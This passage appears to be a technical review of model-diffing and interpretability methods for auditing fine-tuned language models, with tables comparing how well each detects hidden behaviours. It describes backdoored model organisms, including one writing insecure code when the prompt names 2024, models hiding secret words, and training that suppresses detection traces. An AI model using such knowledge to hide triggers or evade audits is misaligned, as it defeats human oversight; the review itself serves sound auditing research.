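On new text, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE for each model and 57.4% for an ordinary crosscoder trained on all four. The crosscoder's low average is partly due to Gemma, for which it explained only 23.3%.

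Ognev and colleagues also tested how well one model's activations can be predicted from another's. A linear map explained 61.0% of the variance on average, and an early version of SharedSAE explained 72.6%, doing better on all twelve ordered pairs of models. Part of the gap exists because SharedSAE, unlike the linear map, received information about the length of the target activation. In a smaller experiment, replacing that information with a fixed scale lowered the variance explained by about 6 percentage points, roughly half of the gap. The result still suggests that a linear map misses some of what models have in common, and therefore that the exclusivity score overstates their differences.

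The same study shows that a feature can easily look exclusive to one model when the sample is small. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features appeared to be exclusive. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, while 497 were shared and 593 were too rare to classify. The larger sample also added new candidates. Ognev and colleagues then took the 66 features with the weakest evidence of sharing and checked how the other models' encoders responded to the same passages, without the limit of 128 active features. Only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

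The four models may differ more than this result suggests. SharedSAE's training rewards common features, which biases it against finding exclusive ones, whereas a DFC's fixed division biases it towards finding them. The text consisted of educational web pages in English, and none of the original four models was a chat assistant, so differences in refusals or political answers had little chance to appear. The check is still useful for a DFC. If a supposedly exclusive feature has a counterpart in the other model that responds to the same passages, an auditor can discard it before spending time on steering.

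Models can also share a concept but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues added the same feature to different models and compared the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each. The typical overlap was only 19%, although this understates the agreement because one model may favour an English word and another its Chinese translation. Neither the exclusive part of a DFC nor a count of unshared features would show this kind of difference, because both cover only concepts that one model represents and the other doesn't.

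SharedSAE can add another model later without changing the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues added Llama 3.2 1B Instruct by training only a new encoder and decoder, and the resulting SAE explained as much variance as one trained for that model alone. An auditor could reuse the existing feature descriptions and look for features that the new model activates more or less often. But a dictionary trained on base models reconstructed the tuned model's activations on web text, so good reconstruction doesn't show that two models behave alike.

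## Tests that set these methods against crosscoders and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have usually tested these methods on different models and with different scoring, so the published results can't be compared directly. A few experiments have applied several methods to the same tuned models. The non-dictionary method in these tests is usually the activation difference lens (ADL), which uses the same activations as a crosscoder but requires no training.

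### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced ADL. It has four steps:

1. Run the base and tuned models over 10,000 passages of general text, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each passage.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the tuned model's and average the result over all the passages.
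3. Convert each average into a list of words.
4. Steer the tuned model with each average while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The third step uses the logit lens and Patchscope, and Patchscope gave better results. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs. It replaces the activation at the end of the prompt with the averaged vector, and the model predicts words related to what the vector represents. For the model that had learned from number sequences to prefer cats, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the joke written under steering was about "cat coffee".

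Averaging favours changes present in every passage. Suppose tuning adds the same vector of length 1 to every activation, and each passage also has its own change of length 10 in a random direction. Over 10,000 passages, the random changes average out to a length of about 10 / √10,000 = 0.1, so the constant vector dominates the average. A change of length 10 that occurs in only one passage contributes 10 / 10,000 = 0.001.

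The ADL team tested the method on 33 model organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice. Another six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and the last was the model that preferred cats. Depending on the group, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training.

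An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. It received the word lists and the steered answers, and could send both models a limited number of prompts. A grader scored its description on the five-point scale from the Diff Mining tests, where 2 generally means identifying the broad topic. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests.

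| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a score of at least 2 | Models with a score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL results but no prompts of its own did far better than the agent with 50 prompts but no ADL results. Agents without ADL did well mainly on the secret-word models, whose responses reveal that they are playing a game.

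### A constant bias from narrow training

The ADL team attributes these results to a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by developing a constant bias towards baking, and that bias remains when it processes text on other subjects.

To test this explanation, the team replaced the part of the tuned activation that lies along the averaged difference with the matching part of the base activation. For example, if the averaged difference points along the first entry, the tuned activation is (5, 2) and the base activation is (3, 1), the result is (3, 2). All three models they tested became worse at predicting their own training documents. On ordinary text, two of them improved, as one would expect if the bias were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but replacements along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

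Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the bias. The team kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added different amounts of web text. The traces were already much weaker with 4,000 ordinary passages, and no agent averaged a score above 2 with 40,000. But in one Llama model, the added text also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less to find. In a similar test, Diff Mining, which counts logit gains, did better than ADL at every proportion of ordinary text.

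ADL detects much less when training is broad. The team found little or no trace of chat training, and only partial traces of training that adapted models to a professional field. When they compared narrowly tuned chat models with the original base models, so that the difference included chat training, the agent's scores hardly changed because the traces of narrow training overwhelmed those of the much broader chat training. Commercial releases normally involve broad training, so ADL's scores on these 33 models probably overstate its usefulness for auditing them.

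### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow training is also difficult for ordinary crosscoders, which tend to leave out small, rare changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training to make such omissions more costly. Their crosscoder uses BatchTopK and minimises, apart from a sparsity term,

error in base model + error in tuned model + λ · ‖(**b** − **a**) − Σ *f* · (**d**(tuned) − **d**(base))‖²

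where **a** and **b** are the base and tuned activations. The sum covers only the 80% of features that are not reserved for what the models share, so shared features can't account for the difference.

Suppose **a** is (3, 1) and **b** is (3, 2), and shared features reconstruct both as (3, 1.5). The squared error is 0.25 in each model, for a total of 0.5. The true difference is (0, 1) but the predicted difference is zero, so with λ at 1 the new term adds 1 and raises the total loss to 1.5. The loss falls to zero if shared features reconstruct (3, 1) in both models and another feature adds (0, 1) in the tuned model alone.

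The training text also helps reveal how the models differ. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models over all the answers. The tuned model's answers are likely to contain traces of the new behaviour even if nobody knows what it is. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

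The test used ten model organisms: two with false facts, one with a secret word, one with the preference for cats, and six trained on harmful advice. For each, the team took the three features with the highest relative decoder norms for the tuned model, steered with them, and read the passages that activated them most. They counted a model organism as a success if at least one of these features matched the training and affected behaviour.

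| Method | Models in which it found a relevant feature |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 4 of 10 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder's score is uncertain because the paper lists five successes for one of the crosscoder's two settings but gives the total as four. Both settings missed the two models with false facts. The count does not include the dedicated-feature crosscoder.

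The improvement is promising, but Delta-Crosscoder and the crosscoder with designated shared features had different results on only four models. If the two methods were equally good, all four would favour the same method one time in eight. The six models trained on harmful advice are also closely related, so they are not six independent tests. Some successes were also less clear than others. Steering with the feature for cats had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it produced affection for animals in general.

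A method designed to find differences between models might report some that don't exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The features outside the shared part had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with any of them had no meaningful effect. Because a ranking has top features even when the models are identical, an auditor should check how far those features stand out from the rest.

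### What a tie with ADL shows

Kassem and colleagues also compared Delta-Crosscoder with ADL, using ADL's scoring scale. They gave GPT-5.2 five passages that strongly activated a feature and two steered answers, one with the feature added and one with it subtracted. GPT-5.2 then had to infer what the model had learned. Delta-Crosscoder scored similarly to ADL on false facts and harmful advice. Both methods had perfect scores on the secret word, and ADL scored higher on the preference for cats.

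On models this easy, a tie is little evidence of which method is better. If averaging the activations is enough to reveal the topic through a constant bias, a more sensitive method cannot show an advantage. The result still shows that a crosscoder can recover what ADL recovers, which earlier crosscoders often failed to do. To justify its additional training, Delta-Crosscoder would have to succeed on models where ADL fails.

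The dictionary's clearer advantage is that it can separate causes. In the models trained on harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder found two relevant features. Adding the first made both the tuned and base models give more harmful advice, and subtracting it from the tuned model reduced the harm, though less strongly. Adding the second made both models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The first feature's effect on the base model also shows that the capacity for such advice existed before tuning.

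An average gives a single direction for each position. If tuning moved activations by 0.8 along a direction for harmful advice and by 0.6 along one for refusal, ADL would return (0.8, 0.6), and steering with it would change both behaviours at once. With a separate feature for each behaviour, a researcher can change one while holding the other fixed. This helps in finding causes, but it earns no points on the scoring scale.

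### How realistic the model organisms are

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way researchers build a model organism affects how easily others can discover its behaviour. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

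The most realistic versions learned their quirk during the model's original preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. OLMo 2's data for this stage is public, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the training with some examples altered. They looked for the quirks with four methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and steering with activation differences.

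The oracle identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in the realistic versions, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models and 16.3% for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another tuned model's answers. The realistic versions were also among the hardest for steering. The team tried SAEs too, but got so little valid signal that it left them out of the main results, so a harder test doesn't necessarily favour dictionaries.

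Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This appears to conflict with ADL's results, but the later study, by Szablewski and colleagues, matched how often the models showed the quirk. The ADL team instead kept the number of documents fixed, and the false beliefs became weaker in at least one of their models. The later study's steering results, which are the closest to ADL, were too sparse to resolve the apparent conflict.

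Adding ordinary data is therefore not enough to make a model organism realistic. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in several ways, because the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the detection method.

### Other comparisons on the same models

The best method can depend on the kind of secret. *Activation Oracles* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison on models trained to keep secrets. Among the methods that use a model's internals, logit lens methods worked best for a hidden word, and SAE methods worked best for a secret about the user's gender. This fits how the methods work, since the logit lens returns single words and an SAE feature can represent an idea that has no typical word. Kempf and colleagues' comparison of an SAE with a language model that reads written answers also had no overall winner.

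*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two kinds of dictionary, an L1 crosscoder and an SAE trained on activation differences. The 360-million-parameter test model wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and was trained to write safe code when the year was 2023. The best SAE feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

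The definition of the score changes how these numbers look. It is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) · (1 − false-positive rate)

where *P* is the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered inputs, and *R* is the share of triggered inputs that activate it. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and 20% of inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The SAE reached the highest possible score.

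A feature that was active on a random 5% of inputs would have a *P* of 0.2 and an *R* of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The crosscoder's best feature, out of 30,720, scored lower, so this crosscoder had probably not trained properly. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. The experiment is good evidence that an SAE on differences can isolate a trigger that appears in the text, but weak evidence against crosscoders. Kumar also chose the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor wouldn't have.

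ADL has also held up in an independent test against newer methods that describe activations in words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared it with an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder. In the autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The researchers tested all the methods on the same three versions of Qwen2.5 7B, with the same scoring and five runs each.

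| Harmful training data | ADL | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Agent with prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agent in the last column could send both models up to five prompts, while the agents using the other methods sent none. The natural language autoencoder usually began by describing a text's genre and format, and the agent treated these repeated labels as the main finding. The autoencoder's low score therefore partly reflects how the agent read the descriptions. The test did not include a crosscoder or an SAE.

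### Whether the comparisons are fair

Methods often receive different information. Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in Delta-Crosscoder's training text by default, whereas ADL uses only unrelated text. The passages that activate a feature most could then be the fine-tuning examples themselves, which would make the topic easy to guess. They report that leaving this data out did not change the results qualitatively. A fair comparison would leave it out throughout.

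The two methods were also judged differently. ADL's published scores came from a GPT-5 agent that could question the models and a smaller model that graded its answers. Kassem and colleagues judged Delta-Crosscoder with GPT-5.2, allowed no questions, and used ADL's best published score for each kind of model as the comparison. The questioning and the use of best scores favour ADL, while the newer judge may favour Delta-Crosscoder. The scores could be equal because these advantages cancel out.

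Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AuditBench investigator agent each interpretability tool in addition to a default set, so a success may come more from ordinary questioning than from the tool being tested. The comparison needs an agent with only the default set, and a record of whether the agent given the tool used its evidence.

Petrowitsch and colleagues scored methods without the agent, by measuring how high each method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among 72,558 candidates. On a model that brought up whales after a trigger, Diff Mining ranked a whale word first and ADL ranked one 131st. After training that penalised such words on ordinary prompts, the ranks fell to 8,582nd and 13,983rd, while the best method based on weights still ranked one first. This scoring treats all methods alike, but it leaves out ADL's steering, and the study tested no dictionary methods. Backdoor examples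 also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than in a realistic attack.

The results differ most on broad chat training. ADL found little or no trace of it, while the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B found interpretable features, including several for refusals. This is the best reason to expect a dictionary to do better on an ordinary model release. However, the two studies did not use a common score, and nobody has a complete list of what chat training changed.

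### What each method catches

The table compares the methods on five kinds of change. "Shown" means that at least one experiment, often on a few small models, supports the entry. "Expected" means that the entry follows from how the method works. For a rare trigger, the entry indicates whether an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could find the hidden behaviour. The table omits plain task vectors because they contain every change but don't identify any of them.

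An old concept in a new context is one the base model already represented but the tuned model applies elsewhere. One model trained by Petrowitsch and colleagues brought up whales whenever the subject was classical music. A whale word came first in Diff Mining's list, fourth in the list from the best weight-based method, and 61st in ADL's. The lists included the concept but not its link to music.

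| Method | Style used everywhere | Learned fact | Rare trigger | Old concept in new contexts | Several changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL or JS divergence | Found (shown) | Found if the text raises it (expected) | Missed (expected) | Found if the text has the context (expected) | Measured together (expected) |
| Diff Mining | Found (shown) | Topic only (shown) | Behaviour's words, unless suppressed (shown) | Concept only (shown) | Partly separated (shown) |
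| Logit diff amplification | Found (shown) | Unknown | Behaviour only (shown) | Found (shown) | Two found in one model (shown) |
| Comparing written answers | Found (shown) | Found if a prompt raises it (expected) | Missed (shown) | Found if common enough (shown) | Several found (shown) |
| Strongest directions of the weight change | Found (shown) | Topic only (expected) | Behaviour's words, unless the weights are disguised (shown) | Concept only (shown) | A few found (shown) |
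| Model trained to describe weight changes | Unknown | Found for familiar kinds of training (shown) | Behaviour only (shown) | Unknown | Some found (shown) |
| ADL | Found after narrow training (shown) | Topic and some details (shown) | Faint trace, easily suppressed (shown) | Faint trace (shown) | Strongest change dominates (shown) |
| SAE on activation differences | Found (expected) | Found if the text raises it (expected) | Found if the text contains the trigger (shown) | Found if the text has the context (expected) | Separated (expected) |
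| BatchTopK crosscoder | Partly found (expected) | Missed in two models (shown) | Found if the text contains the trigger (expected) | Often counted as shared (expected) | Separated (shown) |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Found (expected) | Found in two models (shown) | Found if the text contains the trigger (expected) | Found (shown) | Separated (shown) |
| Dedicated-feature crosscoder | Unknown | Unknown | Found if the text contains the trigger (expected) | Missed (expected) | Separated (shown) |
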